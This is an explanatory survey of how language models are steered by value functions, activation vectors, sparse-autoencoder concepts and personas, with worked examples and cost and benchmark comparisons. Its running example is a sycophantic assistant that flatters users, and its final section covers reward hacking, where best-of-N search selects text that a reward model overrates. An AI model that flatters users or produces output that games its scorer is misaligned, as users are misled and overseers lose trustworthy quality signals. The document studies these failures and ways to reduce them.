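# Steering language models by value functions, internal representations, concepts and personality traits: how the approaches work and compare

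## What is steering, and how do the four approaches differ?

Steering a language model means changing a trained model's behavior towards a chosen target, usually while the model is running and without changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The target can be a topic, a tone, a habit such as flattery, or a whole character. Papers describe steering by value functions, internal representations, concepts or personality traits. Some of these labels describe a way of applying control and others describe the thing to control, so they are not quite four rival techniques.

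### From text to activations and back to text

A language model takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. Such a list is called an activation, or hidden state. In the model used in *Pref-CTRL* (2026), a paper on editing hidden states, it contains 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer reads from a running activation and adds to it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

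After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises the number e to each score and divides each result by their sum. Suppose a user has submitted a poem and the reply so far is "Your poem is". If only three continuations existed, with raw scores of 2 for "wonderful", 1 for "promising" and 0 for "flawed", their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted draw, adds it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next token.

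A developer can intervene in this loop in several places. Changing the prompt changes the input tokens, while changing the activations alters the computation partway through the layers. The developer can also leave the layers alone and change the output probabilities. For example, removing "wonderful" from the list rescales the other two words to 73% and 27%. Changing the weights affects every later computation.

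*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning, prompting and steering to ways of changing a path through a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path. The paper uses "steering" only for changes to activations. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for changes to the output probabilities. This wider definition is more convenient for a comparison because both kinds of method serve the same purpose.

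### The ordinary alternatives: prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting means putting a request into the model's input, such as "Give honest criticism, even when it is unwelcome." It needs no training and no access to the model's internals, though it does act on them. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes how the effects of the prompt's tokens spread up through the layers and reach later positions through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering that acts strongly on some tokens and barely on others.

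Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that prompting has no explicit mechanism for continuously adjusting the strength of a behaviour. A user can ask a model to be "a little less flattering" or "much less flattering", but nobody knows in advance how much the effects of the two requests will differ. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) partly solves this by giving a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) an adjustable strength. It uses contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities and exaggerates the difference.

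Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, which changes its weights. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights, but it takes a lot of computing resources and may damage abilities the model already had. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common way to reduce the resources needed. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA add-on of rank 8 represents the change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% of the original.

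In another variety, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's preferences between answers to train a reward model, which scores the quality of finished text. They then train the language model to earn higher scores. RLHF helped make chat assistants usable, but it is also a possible cause of the problem in the case that follows.

Ostermann and colleagues recommend weight changes for behaviour that should be global and permanent, prompts for quick and exploratory work, and activation changes for temporary or context-dependent adjustments. This is a sensible first guess, but their ratings come from a qualitative reading of earlier papers, not a direct test.

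### One flattering assistant, four ways to change it

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic when it praises every poem and agrees with every opinion. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, note that RLHF can make sycophancy worse, perhaps because the people who compare answers tend to prefer text that agrees with them.

**With a scoring function**, the developer writes down what counts as a good answer as a number, and lets the number decide what the user sees. Papadatos and Freedman trained a small classifier on answers with labels for sycophancy, so that it gave each new answer a sycophancy score *S*. They subtracted a multiple of it from the ordinary reward *R*:

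*new reward = R − λS*

Here λ sets how heavily flattery counts. A language model then wrote up to 32 answers to each request, and the software kept the one with the highest new reward. This procedure is commonly called best-of-N (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026). The test used requests for feedback on 300 poems, in which users said whether they liked or disliked each poem. As the number of candidates grew, the feedback followed the user's taste more closely when the software chose by the ordinary reward, and less closely when it chose by the new one. A value function extends this method to unfinished text by estimating the score that the finished answer will get.

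To build a **steering vector**, the developer collects flattering and honest answers and looks for a direction in activation space that separates them. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) extracted such a direction from about 2,000 pairs of answers and pushed the activations away from flattery at a single layer (22 of 46 in the open model Gemma 2 27B, and 32 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B). They tested the models on philosophical questions on which the user had already stated an opinion. Without steering, Gemma sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. The vector lowered Gemma's rate modestly, by 8.9 percentage points.

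**With a labelled concept**, the developer looks up flattery in a dictionary of directions already extracted from the model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, found an entry for "sycophantic praise". The researchers fixed it at five times its usual maximum and told the model that they had just coined the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The model called the user "an unmatched genius", whereas without steering it replied that the phrase was an old idiom. A developer would want to turn the entry down, and one example of turning it up does not establish how well turning it down works.

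The dictionary is attractive because training it once yields millions of entries. Finding the relevant entry usually takes one or a few prompts, whereas ordinary steering vectors require a new dataset for each behaviour.

**With a personality trait**, the developer asks what sort of character flatters people. Of psychologists' Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), agreeableness is the obvious candidate. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 personas, prompted 13 small open models to adopt them, and measured each persona's agreeableness with a questionnaire. In 9 of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with users' opinions more often. The correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87.

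A developer who wants less sycophancy should probably write a less agreeable character, but much of the benefit may come from assigning any character at all. In most of the models, personas on average lowered sycophancy compared with having no persona. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.36 to an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy was reversed. Agreeableness may also be the wrong trait to lower. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compared steering vectors inside several small models and found, in preliminary results, that the direction for sycophancy was closest to the one for extraversion.

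### Mechanisms and targets

The labels "value function" and "internal representation" describe how a developer steers a model, by scoring text or altering activations respectively, while "concept" and "personality trait" describe what the developer is trying to change. One intervention can therefore fall under several labels. The last two labels don't specify a method. Shah and colleagues, for example, changed personality using only a prompt.

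Kelkar and colleagues compared a purpose-built flattery vector with ready-made vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, taken from a general library whose makers had used no flattery data. They added both kinds of vector at one layer and changed only the description of the target, from a behaviour to a character. On average, the three roles achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, measured as the shift in log-odds between the agreeing answer and the honest one. The role vectors lay almost at right angles to the flattery vector, so the directions were different. In Qwen, however, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the 98% may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

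Authors also use the terms for steering targets differently, so comparing results by label alone will mislead readers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists sycophancy as a persona, next to "evil" and "humorous". *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept" for anything a person can understand, including personality traits. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) reserves "concept" for static properties such as truthfulness and classifies power-seeking under "functions".

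The mechanisms also overlap. Papadatos and Freedman computed their sycophancy score with a classifier that read the reward model's activations. *Pref-CTRL* fully combines steering by value function and steering by internal representation in a single step. A small network estimates the eventual score from the language model's last hidden state, and the software then edits that hidden state in the direction that raises the estimate.

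In "value function", "value" means an estimated score, not a moral value. Einbinder and colleagues estimate the probability that the finished reply will be safe, given the prompt and the words so far. A value of 0.8 means that about eight in ten continuations from that point would be safe. A developer could also use a value function to estimate whether a poem will rhyme.

Human values are different from the values that a value function computes. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, in the simpler version that *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) uses, has ten human values, including benevolence, security and tradition. Any mechanism can be used to steer a model toward them. For example, a value function could be trained to score benevolence. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for 20 values in an extended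 version of the theory. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) targeted 19 values using prompting, activation steering and LoRA, and matched people's value profiles best when they combined LoRA with a prompt.

What each approach requires depends mostly on how it works. Bartoszcze and colleagues note that changing representations requires white-box access, or access to the model's internals, which people who use a closed model over the internet usually don't have. The amount of data needed varies a good deal even within one method. Yang and colleagues used 72 pairs of answers per concept, compared with about 2,000 for the flattery vector.

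| Approach | What the developer must specify | Data | Access to the model | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring function | What counts as a good answer, and how heavily to weigh it | Labelled or ranked answers to train the scorer | Finished answers, or next-token probabilities for control token by token; activations if the scorer reads them | Choice among answers, or output probabilities; sometimes activations |
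| Steering vector | Examples of the behaviour and its opposite, a layer, a strength | Dozens to thousands of contrasting answers per behaviour | Reading and changing activations | Activations |
| Labelled concept | A dictionary entry and a strength | Little per concept, after one large training run for the dictionary | Reading and changing activations, plus a dictionary for that model | Activations |
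| Personality trait | A trait or character, and a direction | None for a persona prompt; contrasting answers for a vector; example dialogues for fine-tuning | Depends on the mechanism: text input, activations or weights | Prompt, activations or weights |

### How researchers score the result

Getting more of the target behaviour is easy if nothing else matters, but pushing the activations hard enough will wreck the text. When Kelkar and colleagues steered Qwen strongly towards a Pacifist role, the model just repeated "the truth that is the truth". A useful measure of steering therefore has to penalise damage to the text.

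The most common one comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares steering methods on hundreds of concepts. The steered model answers everyday instructions that have no particular connection with the concept. A judge model, meaning a second language model that grades the answers, then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: does it express the target concept (*C*), does it address the instruction (*I*), and is it fluent (*F*)? Yang and colleagues, who use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, define a 1 for the concept as partial expression and a 1 for fluency as noticeable errors or awkward phrasing. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

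*overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)*

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. The gap widens as the grades become more uneven. If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0, so grades of 2, 2 and 0 score 0 even though their average is 1.33. That is the right score for a reply that is full of the concept but unreadable.

Researchers average this score over many answers, so it doesn't show how much the answers vary. A method that scores 1.0 may produce mediocre text every time, or perfect text half the time and failures the other half. The score also depends on how the steering strength was chosen. Wu and colleagues picked the best strength on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half, while Yang and colleagues picked it on the full English evaluation set, which they acknowledge may inflate the scores somewhat.

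The overall score also doesn't measure side effects outside its three questions, so a fluent and relevant answer that contains a false fact can still get full marks. Yang and colleagues therefore added separate tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

None of the flattery experiments used this score. Papadatos and Freedman had GPT-4 compare how positive the feedback on a poem was when the user liked the poem and when the user did not. Shah and colleagues detected agreement by matching keywords, and Kelkar and colleagues measured the probabilities of two fixed answers. Because these measures differ, their results cannot be used to rank the four approaches.

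## How can a scoring function steer what a model writes?

In the flattery example, the software wrote up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score. If it could search all possible texts, the highest-scoring one could well be nonsense that exploits a mistake in the reward model. Most methods therefore try to raise the average reward while keeping the steered model close to the original.

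Researchers usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how close the steered model is to the original. For each text the steered model writes, they divide its probability under the steered model by its probability under the original and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many texts. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows when the steered model often writes things the original rarely would. For a whole text, it is the sum of the expected divergences at each token (*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the formula), so many small changes add up.

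The steered model should then maximise

*average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence*

Here β is the steering strength. A large β makes it cheap to depart from the original model. The best possible solution has a simple form:

*steered probability of a text = original probability × exp(β × reward) / Z*

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising model outputs, proves this in a few lines. Suppose the steered model gives one text *y* slightly more probability. The objective gains the reward of *y* and loses (1/β) × (log(steered probability / original probability) + 1). At the best solution this net gain has to be the same for every text, because otherwise the model could do better by moving probability from one text to another. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives the formula. (Many papers use β for the weight on the penalty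 instead, and so divide the reward by β.)

The formula only rescales the original model's probabilities, so if that model would never write a certain text, no reward will make the steered model write it.

### From finished text to unfinished text

Nobody can compute Z, because that requires the reward of every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens.

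The software could instead draw whole texts from the original model and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward). This gives the right distribution, but Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that it can be extremely slow. If steering doubles the probability of the right token at each step, it multiplies the probability of a 20-token text by about a million, so the software may have to throw away about a million texts for each one it keeps. Steering each token separately would take only about two tries per token.

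To steer separate tokens, though, the software needs a score for text that isn't finished. An ordinary reward model has learned to judge complete answers, and its opinion of half a sentence may mean little. A value function fills this gap, and the formula then works one token at a time:

*steered probability of a token ∝ original probability × exp(β × value of the text including that token)*

Suppose a reply about a poem has reached "The last verse is", and the value function rewards feedback that is honest but kind. The model gives three possible continuations probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the value function scores them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. At strength 2, the software doubles each score and uses it as an exponent, multiplying 0.6 by e^0.4, 0.3 by e^1.6 and 0.1 by e^1.0 to get 0.895, 1.486 and 0.272. It then divides each result by their sum, 2.653, which gives new probabilities of about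 0.34, 0.56 and 0.10.

| Next token | Original probability | Value | Probability at strength 2 | Probability at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "perfect" | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.005 |
| "uneven" | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| "dull" | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The average value rises from 0.41 without steering to 0.57 at strength 2 and 0.79 at strength 10. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.16 and then to 1.10. The second increase in value is a little larger than the first, but it adds about six times as much divergence.

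Most papers train the value function to predict the average reward of the finished text. The exact solution requires a different number, which Rohatgi and colleagues define as the logarithm of the average of exp(β × reward), divided by β, where β is the steering strength. If half of the continuations earn 0 and half earn 1, the average reward is 0.5, but the exact value is 0.72 at strength 2 and 0.93 at strength 10. The exact value is higher because the software will steer the later tokens too, so the text will probably be one of the continuations that earn 1.

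### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N selection, the procedure from the flattery example, scores only finished answers, so it avoids the problem of unfinished text. A similar method, rejection sampling, generates answers until one scores above a threshold.

In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested using a reward model to choose the best of several answers. With Llama 3 8B, on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing the best of ten raised the average score from a separate, larger reward model from 5.63 to 6.37, but increased the time per response from 6.5 to 58 seconds. With the older OPT 6.7B, choosing the best of five raised the score only from 3.21 to 3.28. The reward model that chose the answers was very small in these tests, so a better one might have picked better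 answers.

The main weakness of best-of-N is that it scores answers only once they are complete. If an answer goes wrong in the first sentence, the model still writes the rest.

### Reweighting one token at a time

Token-by-token reweighting applies the formula from the table at every step. Scoring the whole vocabulary would be far too slow, so the software usually scores only the most likely next tokens. For example, *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores the top 20.

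Steering every token may not be a good idea, because grammar nearly determines many tokens and a noisy value function can only do harm there. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, tested this by steering only some of the tokens. They compared steering at random positions, at the first few tokens of the reply, where the model's attention reached far back, and where the next token was most uncertain. Choosing by uncertainty worked best. They measured it by entropy, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities.

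They then tested the method on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. In nearly all cases, the best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of the tokens. The best entropy threshold was about 1.0 for most models. The three-token example above has an entropy of 0.90 (using natural logarithms), so the method would not have steered it at that threshold. Harmful prompts made the models more uncertain, so the same threshold led to more steering on the safety tests than on the others.

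When Hu and colleagues steered every token and raised the strength, the smaller Qwen3 models got worse at following instructions. Steering fewer tokens let them use a higher strength and get better results. With 20–40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 base models, which lack the usual assistant training, matched the official assistant versions on most tests. Llama base models caught up on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, apparently because their text was not fluent enough to begin with.

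These scores come from a reward model in the same family (Skywork) as the one that provided the training signal, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. But the relative trends also held when GPT-4o was the judge.

### Searching over blocks of text

Beam search is a compromise between scoring whole answers and scoring single tokens. It keeps several drafts going at once and scores them at intervals. In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the search keeps two drafts and generates two 30-token continuations of each. It then ranks the four results with a value function, keeps the best two and repeats the process until the text is finished.

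*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) includes a variant in which each draft keeps its own best continuation, so that one promising draft can't replace the others. At the end, the software can return the draft with the highest value or take a weighted vote, which adds the weights of drafts that reach the same answer. Voting this way makes sense for a problem with one right answer.

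Beam search has no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, but the text tends to stay fluent because the original model writes all the blocks.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own and picks the better one. Mistral 7B won 19.5% of these comparisons without steering, 22.1% with the best of four answers and 27.5% with beam search. These win rates are corrected for length because judges tend to favor long answers. Both methods generate about four tokens for each one they keep, so beam search's extra gain presumably comes from choosing before the answers are finished. All four models tested with this value function are now old, and beam search beat best-of-four on each of them, although by only 0.6 percentage points on Llama 2 70B.

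### Tree search with a leftover value model

Tree search can look a few tokens ahead along one path, then go back and try another before choosing one, whereas beam search never returns to a draft it has dropped.

Steering with a value function requires a good one, and Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Don't throw away your value model!* that many developers already had one. PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the standard algorithm for RLHF, trains the language model together with a value model that predicts the reward of unfinished text. After training, developers usually kept the language model and discarded the value model.

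Their method, PPO-MCTS, combines the two models with Monte Carlo tree search, which also helped AlphaGo to play Go at a superhuman level. Before writing each token, the software builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current text, walk down the tree. At each point, follow the token with the highest *Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)*. *Q* is the estimated value of taking that token, *p* is its probability under the language model, *N* is the number of visits to the current point, *n* is the number of visits to the token's own branch, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours likely tokens that the search has neglected.
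2. **Expand.** At the end of the path, add the most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. **Evaluate.** Score the text at that point with the value model, or with the real reward if the text is complete.
4. **Back up.** Update the value estimates and visit counts along the whole path.

After 50 rounds, the software chooses the next token according to how often the search visited each branch. The standard algorithm starts new branches with a value of zero, which here made the search stick to the first path it tried, so the researchers gave each new branch the value of its parent.

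In one example, the task was to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" positively. The PPO model on its own gave "bad" the highest probability as the next word, which led to a negative sentence. After looking ahead, the search ranked "person" higher.

Over the whole test set, the share of texts with the desired sentiment rose from 52% to 87% for positive targets and from 65% to 91% for negative ones. Best-of-50 selection gave almost no improvement, but the comparison is a little unfair because the value model chose among the finished texts, and the reward model is better suited to that job. In a second test, the search cut the toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations by 34%. It improved a chatbot much less. The average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and the win rate in human comparisons rose by 5 percentage points.

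Human raters also found the steered texts less relevant to the prompt, a drawback that did not show up in the automatic measures. When the target was negative, 30% preferred the steered texts for relevance and 50% preferred the unsteered ones.

Two further comparisons suggest that the search and the value model both matter. When the researchers used the value model to pick among the top tokens without search, the chatbot's reward fell to 0.89, well below that of the unsteered model. When they kept the search but replaced the value model with the reward model, the reward was 1.70, still slightly below that of the unsteered model.

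### Training the value function

To train a value function, researchers usually have the original model write many texts and a reward model score each one when it is finished. A network then learns to predict that final score from the first token of the text, the first two tokens, and so on. Training minimises the squared error, so the best prediction is the average final score of texts that begin the same way. If "Your poem is" sometimes leads to good answers and sometimes to bad ones, the network should learn a number in between. Where answers are either right or wrong, *Value-Guided Search* trains a classifier that outputs the probability of a right answer.

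In practice, most long prefixes appear only once in the training data, so the network has a single final score to learn from for each. It learns to predict that score at every token in the text, including the harmless ones in a bad answer. Hu and colleagues found that networks trained this way gave nearly the same value to all tokens after the first few, which is little use for choosing between them. They instead required only the average of the predictions over the whole text to match the final score.

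| Qwen3 1.7B, every token steered | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | −6.47 | 1.81 |
| Reward model applied directly to unfinished text | −3.51 | −9.57 |
| Value function, every prediction matches the final score | 12.99 | 3.13 |
| Value function, only the average matches | 16.25 | 5.53 |

The second row confirms the earlier worry about using a reward model to score half a sentence. The method in the last row works in practice, though in theory its new rule only loosely constrains each separate prediction, since many sets of numbers have the same average. Hu and colleagues checked the separate predictions by damaging parts of a text, and the network gave the damaged parts lower values.

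### Repairing value estimates

Another problem with training a value function on the original model's text is that steering changes what the model writes. The value function then has to score kinds of sentences that were rare in its training data, and the mismatch grows as the steering becomes more effective.

Liu, Li and colleagues tried to fix this with a loop called Iterative Value Refinement:

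1. Let the original model write four answers to each prompt, score them and train a value function.
2. Use that value function to steer the model, at strength 2, and collect four new answers to each prompt.
3. Score the new answers and train the value function on them.

They stopped after two rounds of training, because a third added little.

On a dialogue task with Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 preferred the steered model to the original in 77.5% of comparisons. Two older value functions, trained only on the original model's text, reached 65% and 68%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which changes the model's weights to favour the preferred answer in each pair, reached 72%. By the paper's estimate, the loop needed half as much training computation as DPO but eight times as much as the older value functions.

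The second round raised the beam-search reward from 2.8 to 3.1 in dialogue, but only from 4.25 to 4.3 in summarisation. Most of the gain in summarisation, where the unsteered reward was 3.2, came in the first round. The researchers attribute part of that gain to sampling four answers to each prompt instead of one.

A value function trained on one model's text can also steer other models. One that learned from the text of a 3-billion-parameter model improved the reward of a 1-billion and an 8-billion model about as much as that of the original. But a high-scoring answer can still be false. In one of the paper's examples, the steered model wrote that sharks "can't easily go extinct" because of their soft skeletons.

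Even a well-trained value function will have some error, and Rohatgi and colleagues show how small errors can add up over a long text. For example, suppose a model writes only the letters a, b and c, each with equal probability, and is rewarded for never using c. The correctly steered model would write a and b equally often. If the value function overrates any text ending in a by 10%, the steered model instead writes a 52.4% of the time. Over 400 letters, this adds about 10 a's, which is within ordinary random variation. Over 10,000 letters, it adds about 238, nearly five times the ordinary variation, so the steered model rarely writes a text that the correct one would be likely to write.

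One remedy for errors in the value function is to let the software erase tokens as well as add them. At each step it either adds a token or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the value function and the original model. It can therefore undo a bad choice that becomes visible only a few tokens later. With the right probabilities, and under fairly mild conditions, errors in the value of unfinished text no longer grow with length. The method also did better than simpler sampling in tests on balanced brackets and Python test cases, but these tasks are very different from open-ended conversation.

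### Using a tuned model as the scorer

A developer may be able to skip training a value function if someone has already fine-tuned a model for the same goal, because the reward can be recovered from that model. If the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the original's multiplied by exp(β × reward), then dividing them by the original's and taking the logarithm gives β × reward plus a constant.

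The earlier table shows this for single tokens. Suppose its strength-2 column came from a tuned model. For "uneven", the ratio of tuned to untuned probability is 0.56/0.30, and its logarithm is 0.62. For "perfect", the logarithm of 0.34/0.60 is −0.58. The two logarithms differ by 1.2, and dividing by the strength of 2 gives 0.6, which is the difference between the tokens' values (0.8 and 0.2). The ratio is therefore an implicit value function.

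A pair of small models can supply the ratio for a large one if all three share a vocabulary. This method, called emulated fine-tuning, multiplies the large model's probabilities by the small pair's ratio. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter pair in this way to guide models of up to 70 billion parameters.

In one study, implicit value functions worked better for single tokens, and explicit ones (separately trained networks) worked better for whole blocks. In one case, using an explicit function token by token lowered Mistral 7B's score on a reward model from −5.7 to −11.1. Hu and colleagues later got large gains with explicit functions at the token level, so such failures are not inevitable.

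The analysis by Rohatgi and colleagues may explain part of the difference. They show that errors don't build up if the value function is exactly right for *some* reward, even if that reward is the wrong one. A ratio between two complete models meets this condition in the simplest case, while a separately trained network usually doesn't.

Integrated Value Guidance uses implicit values to score tokens and explicit values to score blocks. The table gives win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0 with guidance from the 7-billion-parameter pair.

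| Model | No steering | Implicit, tokens only | Explicit, blocks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.0 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.9 | 16.1 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.5 | 19.6 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.6 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 33.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from the blocks. With a second set of value functions, the combination again helped both Llama models but did worse than blocks alone on Mistral and Mixtral. The simpler method looks like the better choice for most purposes, and the paper also suggests this.

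*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio more aggressively, on the premise that even a perfectly tuned model inherits the original model's tendencies. In the poem example at strength 1, the steered probabilities would be 0.47 for "perfect" and 0.43 for "uneven", so the tuned model would still favour the worse word because the original gave it a much higher probability. The ratio is higher for "uneven" (1.42) than for "perfect" (0.78).

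Alignment-Aware Decoding therefore picks the token with the highest ratio rather than the highest probability. On its own, this rule would produce gibberish, because a nearly impossible token can have a huge ratio if tuning made it slightly more likely. So the method first removes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability under the tuned model.

Berdoz and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models on six preference datasets, tuning the models with DPO using small add-ons (LoRA). Their method earned the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, ahead of ordinary decoding, best-of-two selection and emulated fine-tuning. When they changed all the weights during tuning, it came first in only 8 of 12 combinations, perhaps because the tuned model had already learned more of the preferences. Results were mixed for models tuned with PPO.

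Forty people also made 502 comparisons between answers from one of the Llama models. They preferred Alignment-Aware Decoding to the tuned model's ordinary output 58.7% of the time, compared with 72% when the reward model was used to judge. They ranked best-of-two selection last, below even the untuned model, although it was in the middle by reward score. The new method seems to improve answers, but the reward scores probably exaggerate by how much.

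### What guided decoding costs

Fine-tuning costs a lot once. Guided decoding costs something for every answer, and the amount varies enormously between methods.

| Procedure | Extra work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | Nine more complete answers, plus scoring | 58 seconds per response instead of 6.5 (Li and colleagues) |
| Reweighting every token | A value for each likely candidate, at every token | 2.7 to 4.4 times as long as reweighting every fourth token (Liu, Li and colleagues) |
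| Reweighting uncertain tokens | The same, at about 20% of tokens | About a quarter of the computation of best-of-8, for a similar reward (Hu and colleagues) |
| Beam search, two drafts with two continuations each | Four tokens written for each one kept, and a value for each block | Little extra time when the drafts run side by side (Liu, Zhou and colleagues) |
| PPO-MCTS, 50 rounds | Up to 50 runs of two models for each token | Up to 100 times as long, less whatever the software can reuse from the previous tree (Liu, Cohen and colleagues) |
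| Alignment-Aware Decoding | A second model at every token | About half the normal speed on one graphics processor, three quarters on two (Berdoz and colleagues) |

Developers can save time by steering less often. Liu, Li and colleagues applied their value function at every second or fourth token and matched the rewards from steering every token. Hu and colleagues combined sparse steering with best-of-N and needed three to six times fewer runs of the language model for the same quality. Their method still requires keeping a second model in memory, but that model can be smaller. A 4-billion-parameter value model successfully guided a 14-billion-parameter language model.

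Li and colleagues went further and had a small model do most of the writing. They tuned a model of half a billion parameters on human preferences and had it draft a few tokens at a time. Llama 3 8B then checked the whole draft at once. The software accepts a drafted token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the small model did before tuning. Otherwise, it accepts the token only some of the time, and after a rejection it draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. If the small model has learned the preferences perfectly, the output follows exactly the steered distribution that the formula at the start of this section gives for the large model.

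The method took 10.7 seconds per response, about a fifth of the time best-of-ten took. Its average reward was 6.14, a gain roughly two thirds as large as best-of-ten's. On the two OPT models, it was faster than best-of-five and performed better. Its weakness is the small model, which may not have learned the preferences well and may fail on tasks unlike those it trained on.

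## When does a higher score stop meaning better text?

Whatever the search method, the software selects text by its score, which only approximates what people want. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B write ten answers to each of 300 prompts and ranked the answers with several public reward models. Two of these, UltraRM and a Skywork model, ordered 40% of the pairs of answers differently. They ranked the same answer first for only 20% of the prompts, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

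Taking the highest of many scores makes such errors worse. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the more answers the software compares, the more likely it is to find a badly overrated one. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Researchers call it reward hacking when the score keeps rising while the true quality falls. The term often describes training, but it also applies to guided decoding, where the weights never change and the search alone finds text that the scorer overrates.

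### How quality rises and then falls

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small best-of-N example. Each answer in the example has a rank *x* between 0 (the lowest score) and 1 (the highest), and its true quality is about 34 × *x*¹² × (1 − *x*). Quality rises with the score up to the 92nd percentile, where it reaches 1, then falls to zero at the top. The average quality of the highest-scoring of *N* answers is about 34*N* / ((*N* + 12)(*N* + 13)).

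| Candidates | Average rank of the winner | Chance that the winner is in the top 5% | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 46% | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 87% | 0.49 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 98% | 0.32 |

The highest-scoring of 12 candidates is usually a good answer, but the highest-scoring of 80 is nearly always one of the few that the reward model scores too high.

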